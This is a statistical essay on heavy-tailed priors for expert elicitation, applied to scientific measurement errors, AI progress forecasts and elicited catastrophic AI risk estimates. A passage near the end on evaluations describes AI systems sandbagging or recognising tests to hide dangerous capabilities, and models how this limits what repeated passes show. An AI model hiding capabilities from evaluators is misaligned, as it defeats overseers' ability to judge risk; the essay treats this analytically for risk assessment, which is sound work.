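*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial. The control group has 50 patients, and the prior for its mean contains as much information as 100 more. The expert's part of the prior and the wider part start with equal weights. If the wider part has a variance of 1, equivalent to the information in one patient, the weights become equal again when the observed mean is about 1.9 predicted standard deviations from the expert's.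 If the variance is 10¹⁰⁰, they become equal again at about 15 standard deviations. Until then, the analysis relies almost entirely on the expert's prior, even when the conflict is overwhelming.

A variance of 1 also has a drawback. The wider part still pulls the control group's estimate by about 2% of the conflict, so the trial's false-positive rate eventually approaches 100% as the conflict grows. Ratta and colleagues recommend a large variance, with the weights adjusted to match. In their example, raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 requires cutting the expert's initial weight from 50% to about 1% to keep the balance between the two parts nearly unchanged. The weight then no longer measures trust in the expert, so an analyst who sets it according to that trust will give the expert far too much influence.

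## Finding out what tails an expert's belief has

Choosing a heavy-tailed prior means choosing a number, such as the degrees of freedom of a Student-t or the weight of the wider component of a mixture. An expert's answers to the usual elicitation questions give little information about this number, because the questions are about the middle of the distribution and the number describes the tails.

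### What a median and a range leave open

Suppose an expert gives a median of 0 and a 90% range from −1.64 to 1.64. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 fits these answers exactly. So do a Student-t with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.82 and a Cauchy with a scale of 0.26.

| Percentile | Normal | Student-t, five degrees of freedom | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
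| 95th | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 2.75 | 8.29 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 4.81 | 82.9 |

The differences are even larger for rates. If an expert says that the 95th percentile of a rate is ten times the median, a normal curve on the log-rate puts the 99.9th percentile at 76 times the median, the Student-t at 840 times, and the Cauchy at about 10⁵⁰ times.

Asking for quartiles as well would distinguish the Cauchy, because its middle half is so narrow, but it would not separate the normal from the Student-t. If the expert's median is 30 and the 90% range runs from 10 to 50, the upper quartile is 38.2 with the normal and 37.2 with the Student-t, and few people can state a quartile that precisely. The two curves differ more at the 99th percentile, 58 against 63, but the expert must then judge a one-in-a-hundred chance.

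In practice, the tails often depend on which distributions the software offers. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes a package that fits experts' judgements for clinical trials with six families of distribution: beta, normal, gamma, lognormal, exponential and Weibull. It does not include the Student-t. Users can add a vague component to the fitted prior, and in Penn's example it has a weight of 20%. By choosing this weight, the analyst makes a strong claim about how often experts are badly wrong.

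### Asking how the expert would respond

O'Hagan and Pericchi suggest asking the expert a "what if" question to learn about the tails. If the next observation flatly contradicted the expert, would the expert believe the observation, keep the original view, or wait for more evidence? Each answer corresponds to a different pair of tails.

| The expert's answer | Tails of the prior | Tails of the data's errors |
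|---|---|---|
| Believe the observation | Heavier | Lighter |
| Keep the original view | Lighter | Heavier |
| Wait for more evidence | Heavy | Equally heavy |

An expert who would wait for more data needs a posterior with two peaks, so that a further observation can favor one of them. Using normal distributions for both the prior and the data suits an expert who would settle on a value between the two, however far apart they were. People rarely say they would do this, and none of the three answers implies it.

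The expert's answer depends on both their belief about the quantity and how much they trust the measurement. A facilitator can separate the two by first describing the measurement, for example as having normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the expert accepts this, the facilitator asks what their new best estimate would be if the reading were 6, and what it would be if the reading were 12. The table gives the answers that four priors imply, all with the same median and 90% range as before.

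| Prior | Estimate after a reading of 6 | Estimate after a reading of 12 | Prior chance of being more than 6 from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2 in a billion |
| Double exponential | 4.6 | 10.6 | 0.02% |
| Student-t, five degrees of freedom | 4.9 | 11.5 | 0.07% |
| Cauchy | 5.6 | 11.8 | 2.8% |

Comparing the expert's answers for the two readings is more informative than either answer alone. Someone with a normal prior subtracts twice as much from the larger reading as from the smaller one. With a double exponential prior, the correction is 1.4 for both readings, and with the other two priors, the correction for the larger reading is roughly half that for the smaller one. An expert who knows nothing about distributions may still be able to say whether a more extreme reading deserves a larger or a smaller correction.

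These answers are still about an imagined event, and people may overestimate how readily they would give up a view, particularly in front of a facilitator who plainly thinks they should. The facilitator can use the last column to check the answers, by asking the same expert whether a 2.8% chance of being that far out seems reasonable.

### Belief or behaviour

The table of percentiles supports Fúquene and colleagues' argument for choosing between tails by their robustness when an expert cannot tell them apart. An expert cannot distinguish two curves whose upper quartiles differ by one unit on a range 40 units wide. If the expert is indifferent between them, the analyst can pick the one that behaves better when the data conflict with the expert's belief, without contradicting the expert.

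The objection is that a prior is a claim about the world, and wanting an analysis to turn out a certain way is not evidence for that claim. An analyst who picks a Cauchy prior on a log-rate because data can override it has also asserted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is at least 10⁵⁰ times the median, which no expert believes. People with different interests could also want different priors. A company confident in its safety record would want one that data can override, while a critic who suspects under-reporting would want one that data cannot easily override, and both could call their choice robust.

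If an expert updates by Bayes' rule, a complete description of how they would respond to data also describes their prior belief. Tweedie's formula makes this exact when the data have normal errors of known variance. In that case, the posterior mean after an observation x determines the slope of log m at x, where m is the density that the prior predicts for the data. If the expert could state a posterior mean for every possible x, integrating the slopes would give log m up to a constant, which is fixed because m must integrate to 1. Only one prior can produce a given m when the errors are normal, so the expert's responses determine the whole prior, including its tails.

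An honest answer to the "what if" question is therefore evidence of what the expert believes. But an expert's answers can conflict. Someone might say they would move their estimate to 5.6 after a reading of 6, yet find a 2.8% chance of being that far out absurd. The analyst should then show the expert both numbers and ask which one to change. The expert may accept both numbers from a Student-t with five degrees of freedom, which moves the estimate to 4.9 and gives only a 0.07% chance of being that far out.

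An analyst can fairly use robustness to choose among priors that the expert cannot tell apart, but not to justify a prior whose consequences the expert rejects. An analyst who knows how often people in the expert's position have been wrong can instead use that record to choose the tails, which then express the analyst's own belief about the expert.

### How often stated uncertainties fail

The largest record of this kind is in *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), which collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined stated uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors were normal, about 5% of these ratios would exceed 2, and fewer than one in a million would exceed 5.

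| Field | Measurements | Ratios above 2 | Ratios above 5 | Degrees of freedom of best-fitting Student-t | Its scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Physical constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

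In four of the five fields the scale is close to 1, so the stated uncertainties describe ordinary errors fairly well and fail mainly in the tails. In the laboratory comparisons they fail for ordinary errors too. Those laboratories did not know what value to expect or what the others had found. In physics, by contrast, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence them. Bailey thinks removing this influence would make the tails in physics heavier. Experts who have seen each other's estimates may likewise look more reliable than they are.

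Some errors fall outside any range a careful person would give. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider, nobody suspected that local railway traffic affected measurements of the Z boson's mass. Current leaked from the electric rail lines, flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed the magnetic field.

Smaller studies also found heavy tails. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) examined particle lifetimes that physicists had measured about twenty times each. It favours a Student-t over a normal and finds that experimenters tend to understate their uncertainty. Bailey also used results from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of 87 pairs of original and repeated results, 31% differed by more than 2 combined uncertainties and 2.3% by more than 5. After allowing for journals' preference for striking results, he found this consistent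 with a Student-t with about three degrees of freedom.

Other researchers have found exponential tails, which are lighter. In the 1990s the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter and his colleagues reported roughly exponential tails in the errors of past energy forecasts. Several studies of nuclear and particle data did too, but Bailey notes that they all left out some measurements. The largest covered 315 quantities and dropped the 20% of the data that disagreed most. Even so, disagreements beyond about 5 combined uncertainties were more common in these studies than they would be with exponential tails.

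The heaviness of the tails varies across science. For physical standards measured by six leading national laboratories, Bailey found a Student-t with about ten degrees of freedom, which is fairly close to a normal. For chemical analyses by the same laboratories, the figure was about two, so even a good institution can evidently estimate its errors well in one kind of work and badly in another.

Bailey's figures describe the errors of measurements, so they are more direct evidence about the data's tails than about an expert's prior. He estimates that single medical measurements have errors with about 2.8 degrees of freedom, or a credence of 3.8. A Student-t prior with five degrees of freedom has a credence of 6. As the conflict between such a prior and the data grows, the posterior ends up following the data if their errors are normal, but it ends up following the prior if the data are a single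 medical measurement with errors as heavy-tailed as Bailey estimates. An analyst who gives the expert a heavy-tailed prior and the data normal errors in effect assumes that only the expert can be badly wrong, which Bailey's evidence contradicts.

### From a miss rate to degrees of freedom

A more direct test is to ask experts for ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst can check. Roger Cooke, who developed the classical method of combining experts' judgements, has built a database of studies that include such tests. An expert typically gives a median and a 90% range for about ten of these quantities.

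An analyst can convert a miss rate into degrees of freedom by assuming that the stated range has the right scale and only the wrong tails. The analyst fits a normal curve to the range, then switches to a t distribution with the same scale and lowers its degrees of freedom until the observed share of cases falls outside the range. For 90% ranges, a miss rate of 10% corresponds to a normal distribution, 16% to five degrees of freedom, 20% to three, 24% to two and 35% to one, which is a Cauchy distribution.

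This conclusion about the tails depends mostly on the assumed distribution. With a normal distribution 40% wider than the expert stated, the true value would fall outside the expert's interval 24% of the time, the same rate as with a Student-t with two degrees of freedom. The two differ only in how far outside the interval the misses fall.

| Distribution of the truth | Outside the stated range | More than twice as far out as its limits | More than three times as far out |
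|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as stated | 10% | 0.1% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Normal, 40% wider | 24% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Student-t, two degrees of freedom | 24% | 8.1% | 3.9% |

To tell the last two rows apart, the analyst needs enough cases to see severe misses. Over ten independent questions, the chance of no miss in the third column is 82% under the wider normal and 43% under the Student-t, so a record without one is only weak evidence against the Student-t. Over fifty questions, the chances fall to 38% and 1.4%, and such a record would be strong evidence against the Student-t.

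Ten questions are too few to estimate even the miss rate precisely. If an expert misses three times in ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. That range includes the miss rate of a perfectly calibrated normal and rates higher than that of a Cauchy with the stated scale.

One unusual case can also change a fitted tail. Bailey's best fit to 320 measurements of only seven physical constants has 1.8 degrees of freedom. Without Newton's gravitational constant, whose measurements are notoriously inconsistent, the best fit has 3.2.

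Some experts' track records justify a wider prior, whatever its tails. In the studies that O'Hagan described, 95% ranges contained the truth perhaps 65% of the time, so they missed it about 35% of the time. A Cauchy prior with the scale implied by the stated range would miss only 30% of the time, so even lowering the degrees of freedom to one would not match those studies. The prior has to be widened first. Gagnon's results on overconfident experts support this, since a Student-t prior does not reject a spread that is too small.

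When each expert has few recorded cases, it seems best to estimate the tails from the pooled records of many experts and use the individual's own record only to adjust the width. This assumes that experts err in similar ways. The difference between physical standards and chemical analyses makes that assumption doubtful.

### How AI forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people, some specialists and others superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting world events), to predict developments related to threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of those 38 concerned the performance of AI systems.

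| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all of them together would be about one in 32,000, and the experts' about one in 500. But they were not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been surprised by all four. The four questions therefore provide little more information about tails than one would.

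The forecasters missed in the opposite direction on climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Those medians were too high by factors of 32 and 60, so errors in this kind of forecast are better measured on a log scale.

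Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. A good record on benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust one participant's estimate of catastrophic risk over another's, and a miss rate measured on short-term questions may not apply to those estimates.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had given intervals for five forecasts, and two missed because they predicted slower progress than occurred. That is weak evidence of overconfidence, since someone with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would miss at least two out of five about 8% of the time.

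In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on a faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. Todd explains his score by writing that his forecasts were often halfway between the two, and progress then followed the faster trend. He had reached by judgement the same kind of compromise that Bayes' rule produces when both sources are normal. A forecast with two peaks, one for each trend, would have put more probability on what happened.

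### The revisions of 2026

Forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human experts have also changed, though nobody can score them yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert expected this in 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

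Those quartiles barely constrain how likely the panel thinks a very early arrival is. If we fit curves to the experts' lower quartile and median, using the logarithm of the number of years after 2026, a normal curve gives a 0.3% chance of arrival by 2028, a Student-t with five degrees of freedom gives 1.6%, and a Cauchy gives 8%.

The same panel had been revising its forecasts towards larger effects. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both in mid-2025 and in this survey. Their expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes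 by 8 May, before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, revised more sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August distribution had put the probability of a factor that high by November below 4%. They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds that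 it would arrive before 2029.

This was a "what if" question that came up in practice, and the group believed the observation. But the observation was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. A model with heavy tails on both the forecast and the estimate would have changed the forecast less and kept some probability on METR being wrong. However, the group had evidence besides METR's report, since several simpler extrapolations also pointed to 2027 or 2028.

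### Misses in one direction

In most of these misses, AI advanced faster than people expected. Heavier tails on both sides are a poor remedy for that. Suppose the truth tends to fall 1.5 standard deviations above a forecaster's median, with a further normal error of standard deviation 1. The forecaster's 90% ranges then miss 44% of the time. Explaining that miss rate by tails alone would take a distribution with heavier tails than a Cauchy. To reduce the misses to 10% without moving the median, the forecaster would have to make every range 69% wider, and half of the added width would be at the low end, where the truth hardly ever falls. Moving the median up by 1.5 standard deviations would also reduce the misses to 10%, without widening the ranges.

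An analyst should plot the signed errors of an expert's past estimates before fitting any tail, because a miss rate does not show whether the errors tend to fall in one direction.

It is hard to know whether the bias will last. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. By November 2026, the speed-up implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the same scenario. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) records that the group's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Correcting the group's forecasts for bias at the start of 2026 would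 therefore have moved the dates in the wrong direction.

A shift of the centre estimated from a few years of one technology is uncertain, and the prior should include that uncertainty. One way to do this is to treat the shift as an unknown with its own distribution, centred on the average past error. The spread of that distribution widens the forecast on both sides, and its centre moves the forecast towards the side where past errors fell. With only one or two independent episodes, the spread would have to be large compared with the shift.

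## Which tails suit elicited estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Surveys about catastrophic AI risk usually ask each expert for a single probability. An answer of 5% gives an analyst a centre for a prior, but not its spread or the shape of its tails. The analyst has to set those by asking more questions or by assuming how wrong such experts can be.

### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of experts and superforecasters made in May and June 2026. The panel gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for their Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Experts in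 a Delphi study see each other's answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own.

Two other sources show how much people disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both the median and the mean from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were specialists.

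| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Medians of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | Medians of 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, if nobody adds safeguards | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean of 21.5% by 2030 |
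| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |
| Participants in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% (concerned) and 0.12% (sceptical) by 2100 |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. The first and third rows both include estimates for 2030, but one event is hundreds of times deadlier than the other. In Saeri and colleagues' study, a loss of $100 billion with no deaths would also count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so such events seem far more likely than mass death. As with the rotavirus trials, an analyst should check that two estimates describe the same event before treating them as conflicting.

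Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly reworded version of the 2023 question. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

The researchers' mean in 2023 was three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. If their answers were normally distributed on the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of about 2.4 would produce that mean and median, and the middle half of the answers would run from about 1% to 21%. This spread measures how much the researchers differ from each other, not how unsure each one is, since two people can disagree even when both are certain.

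Published intervals can make this confusion worse. Saeri and colleagues report a mean of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of experts, and surveying more experts would narrow it even if nobody knew any more about AI. An analyst who mistook it for the panel's uncertainty would use a prior with a standard deviation of only 0.14 on the log-odds scale. If that prior had normal tails, a new estimate with a standard error of 1 on the same scale would move the result only 2% of the way from the prior mean to the new estimate.

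Estimates for different scenarios give a better idea of how unsure one person might be. For both 2050 and 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates under slow and rapid AI progress differ by about 1.7 in log-odds. Someone who agreed with both medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 just from not knowing which scenario will happen. A standard deviation of 1 for one expert therefore seems reasonable, although we would have to ask the expert to know.

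An analyst can keep the views of people who disagree separate in a mixture, rather than averaging them, and let the data change the weights. Suppose the concerned and sceptical groups start with equal weight, each has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and a new risk model gives 30%. If the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the odds become about 5,200 to 1 in favour of the concerned group. If the errors are Cauchy with the same quartiles, the odds are 34 to 1. Few people would accept that one risk model could settle the dispute as decisively as odds of 5,200 to 1 imply. An analyst who uses a mixture therefore still has to choose tails, because the tails of the new model's errors determine how quickly one group loses its weight.

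### The distributions in published risk models

Some researchers ask experts for ranges as well as best guesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could help criminals and governments carry out cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

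Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each quantity they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Murray and colleagues fitted beta distributions to the probabilities. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. If the best guess is m, the distribution's mean is (a+4m+b)/6.

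They chose these families partly because bounded distributions rule out "unrealistic or impossible estimates". A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but the limits of a PERT distribution are only estimates. They come from fitting the curve to an expert's range, so the expert may never have said that values beyond them were impossible.

No amount of data can move a posterior past such a limit, because the prior density there is zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Suppose a PERT prior for the number of attacks in a year runs from 10 to 200 with a best guess of 50, and investigators then count 1,000 attacks in one year. With a Poisson model for the count, the posterior mean is about 199 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.5. A second year with 1,000 attacks would move the mean to 199.5 and make the posterior even narrower. This is worse than the compromise between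 two normal distributions, which would move towards the data as more accumulated.

The problem does not yet affect the cyber models, because they do not update on incidents. They draw random values from the experts' distributions and multiply them to produce a distribution of annual damage. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), mentions gamma and lognormal distributions as alternatives for quantities such as costs, but keeps to the beta family because it is simple and conjugate. Conjugacy is useful only for updating, so the models currently have the limits of the beta family without its main benefit.

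Bounded inputs can still produce very skewed results. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each simulation from one expert at a time, so the final distribution preserves the disagreement between experts. In the ransomware model, the mean damage is above the 75th percentile, and the tail becomes heavier as the assumed AI becomes more capable. This tail comes from multiplying uncertain quantities and mixing the estimates of experts who disagree, and it ends at the largest value the bounded inputs allow.

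Both papers say that extreme losses need separate treatment. The damage from one attack probably has a fat tail, but the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that the method probably underestimates total risk when losses are fat-tailed.

The other eight cyber models have no human estimates of how much AI helps attackers, so Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware model, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers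 for decisions.

### Adding data to judgement

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 specialists. They distinguish experimental data such as benchmark results, historical data such as incident reports, and expert judgement. They want future models to combine all three, but they say it is still an open problem how to do this in a principled way.

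These sources overlap. Jackson and colleagues note that experts need evaluations or real incidents to base their judgements on. If an expert estimates 5% after reading about a benchmark result, and an analyst then updates that estimate on the same result, the analyst counts the evidence twice. Heavy tails don't fix this, since the theorems on rejection assume that the errors of the prior and the data are independent. An analyst could avoid some of the double counting by asking for estimates before showing experts the new data, or by recording what each expert has already seen.

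Participants in the workshop said that companies tend to publicise successes and leave out failures, and that incident reports often don't show which tools the attackers used. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. Sources can differ widely in their estimates of the damage from one incident. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says reports of AI incidents are still too scarce for robust statistics, and that old incidents may reveal little about new systems.

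Benchmarks are plentiful, but according to Jackson and colleagues, they are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. The cyber models rely on expert judgement again to turn a benchmark score into a probability of harm. Their output is therefore partly another expert opinion, and an analyst shouldn't assume its errors are small and thin-tailed, like those of a laboratory measurement.

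### When experts say 1% and a risk model gives 30%

Suppose a group of experts agrees on a prior for the probability of an AI catastrophe, centred on 1% with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Its 90% range is about 0.2% to 5%. A new risk model then gives 30%, with an error standard deviation that is also 1. The log-odds are −4.60 and −0.85, so the two estimates are 3.75 apart. If both distributions are normal, a gap at least that large has a probability of 0.8%.

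The table shows how the posterior depends on the tails. Every distribution has the same quartiles as a normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the Student-t has five degrees of freedom. The figures come from applying Bayes' rule numerically to this invented case, not from a published study.

| Experts' prior | Error of the risk model | Posterior median | 95% interval | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
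| Normal | Normal | 6% | 1.6% to 21% | 7% |
| Student-t | Normal | 10% | 1.9% to 47% | 14% |
| Double exponential | Normal | 13% | 2.2% to 52% | 17% |
| Cauchy | Normal | 18% | 2.2% to 65% | 23% |
| Normal | Cauchy | 2% | 0.2% to 16% | 3% |
| Student-t | Student-t | 6% | 0.6% to 43% | 11% |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 6% | 0.3% to 62% | 15% |

The posterior median varies by a factor of nine, from 2% to 18%, even though the experts' best guess, the risk model's result and all the quartiles stay the same. The posterior mean, which is what matters for a one-off event, varies by a factor of nearly seven.

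Three combinations have a median of 6% but describe different beliefs. With two normal distributions, the 95% interval excludes both 1% and 30%, which means confidently rejecting both sources. With two Student-t distributions, the posterior also has a single peak at 6%, but the interval includes both values. With two Cauchy distributions, the posterior has one peak near 1% and another near 27%, and 6% is the least likely value between them.

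The Student-t prior keeps the estimate closer to the experts' figure than the double exponential does, even though its tails are heavier. At this distance between the experts' figure and the data, the Student-t's pull toward the experts is still close to its maximum, and it would become weaker than the double exponential's only in a larger conflict. An analyst who chose a Student-t expecting the data to override the experts would therefore not get that result here.

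The assumed widths matter as much as the tails. The human and simulated versions of the ransomware model sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, or 2.3 on the log scale. If two independent estimates of equal quality typically differ by that much, each has an error of about 1.6 rather than the assumed 1. This rough figure comes from a single comparison, but with two normal distributions it would lower the posterior median from 6% to 2.8%. Keeping the error at 1 but setting the width of the experts' prior to 2.4, the spread between AI researchers, would instead raise the median to 20%, slightly more than with the Cauchy prior. It therefore makes sense to check that both standard deviations measure the right thing before arguing about tails.

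### Which source should give way

The choice between 2% and 18% depends on how each source could be wrong, which differs among incidents, evaluations and risk models.

A confirmed catastrophe, or a confirmed near miss of the right kind, would be hard to explain away. If experts had called such events nearly impossible, the posterior should then follow the data over their estimates. This favours a heavy upper tail on the experts' prior and a light-tailed model for the count of events, with an explicit allowance for false reports.

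Most AI incidents, however, are much smaller than the catastrophes in the surveys. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50% chance that AI will cause an accident with 50 deaths in the next few decades, and a more worried colleague gives 75%. If the accident happens, it contradicts neither view, so even if nobody disputes it, the odds in favour of the colleague's view rise by a factor of only 1.5. To learn more from it, an analyst needs a model of how often smaller accidents precede catastrophes, and that model will again depend on judgement.

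Unlike an incident, a reassuring evaluation can be misleading because the evaluators did not try hard enough to bring out a dangerous capability, or because the system deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Participants in the workshop also worried that systems may recognise when they are being tested. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls this kind of failure a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk, because it would distort every risk model that uses the evaluations. The paper expects the probability of such a failure to matter more than any other parameter.

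Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, and that an evaluation detects the capability 95% of the time when present and never raises false alarms. If the system passes, the probability falls to 0.05%. Ten independent passes would make it negligible. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a dangerous system would hide the capability in every test. One pass then lowers the probability to 0.15%, and ten passes lower it only to 0.10%. Further passes can't reduce it much more, because a system that hides the capability would pass them all.

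The errors of evaluations have unequal tails because an evaluation can greatly underestimate a danger, for reasons that are well understood, and repeating the evaluation doesn't correct the error. The asymmetry would remain if the capability it missed were beneficial, so it reflects how evaluations work and not the analyst's caution.

Alarming evaluations can mislead too. A system may solve a difficult hacking exercise but be of little use to real attackers, who face defenders that adapt. An analyst who estimates harm from a high benchmark score therefore also needs an error distribution with a fairly heavy tail, even if the score leaves little doubt that the capability exists.

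Risk models provide the weakest grounds for overriding experts, because much of their content comes from experts. They can still improve on a direct guess, since breaking a catastrophe into steps can reveal an overlooked pathway and show exactly which estimates people disagree about. But Jackson and colleagues note that models usually cover only some of the possible scenarios, which makes their totals too low, and that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. If the experts' 1% and the risk model's 30% both rest on judgement, neither should get normal errors while the other gets heavy tails.

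### Comparing the options

A Cauchy prior is too heavy-tailed a default for most people who say that a one-off catastrophe has a 1% probability. Their answer is in effect the mean of their prior, but a Cauchy centred on 1%, with the quartiles used above, has a mean of 6.3%. Bringing the mean back to 1% with the same spread would require a median of about one in two billion. The Cauchy centred on 1% also gives a 5.7% chance that the probability is above 30%, compared with about one in 11,000 for the normal. The case for a Cauchy is that it lets data override experts, and there is some evidence that this matters. In Bailey's collection of scientific measurements, comparisons between laboratories had tails nearly as heavy as a Cauchy's, and forecasters' recent record on AI shows that they can miss badly.

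A Student-t with three to five degrees of freedom is easier to defend. Bailey's best fits for medicine and particle physics had about three degrees of freedom. With five degrees of freedom and a centre of 1%, the prior's mean is 2.0%, close to the normal's 1.6%, and it gives a 0.5% chance that the probability is above 30%. An expert might accept both figures. When the data also have Student-t errors, the posterior widens as the conflict grows, which makes the conflict visible. The main weakness is that moderate conflicts can still end in a compromise, as they do in the table. A Student-t prior also cannot correct for an expert's stated range being far too narrow, as Gagnon's results show.

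A double exponential prior on the log-odds gives experts a bounded pull on the estimate. This is easy to explain and suits experts whose reasons would still carry some weight after surprising data, for example because they understand a physical or institutional barrier to catastrophe. The prior also performed better than a normal prior in Kadhem's simulations when one source was corrupted. But the pull grows as the stated range narrows, so experts would gain influence by being overconfident. If the experts in the example halved their range, the pull would double and the posterior median would fall from 13% to 5%.

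Unequal tails are best justified when someone can name the mechanism behind them, such as hidden capabilities. Another example is a record with no catastrophes, after which a very heavy lower tail can make the estimate absurdly low. A history of errors in one direction is a weaker reason, since the analyst can move the centre instead. Each tail also needs its own justification, and two analysts could easily choose opposite tails that suit their existing views.

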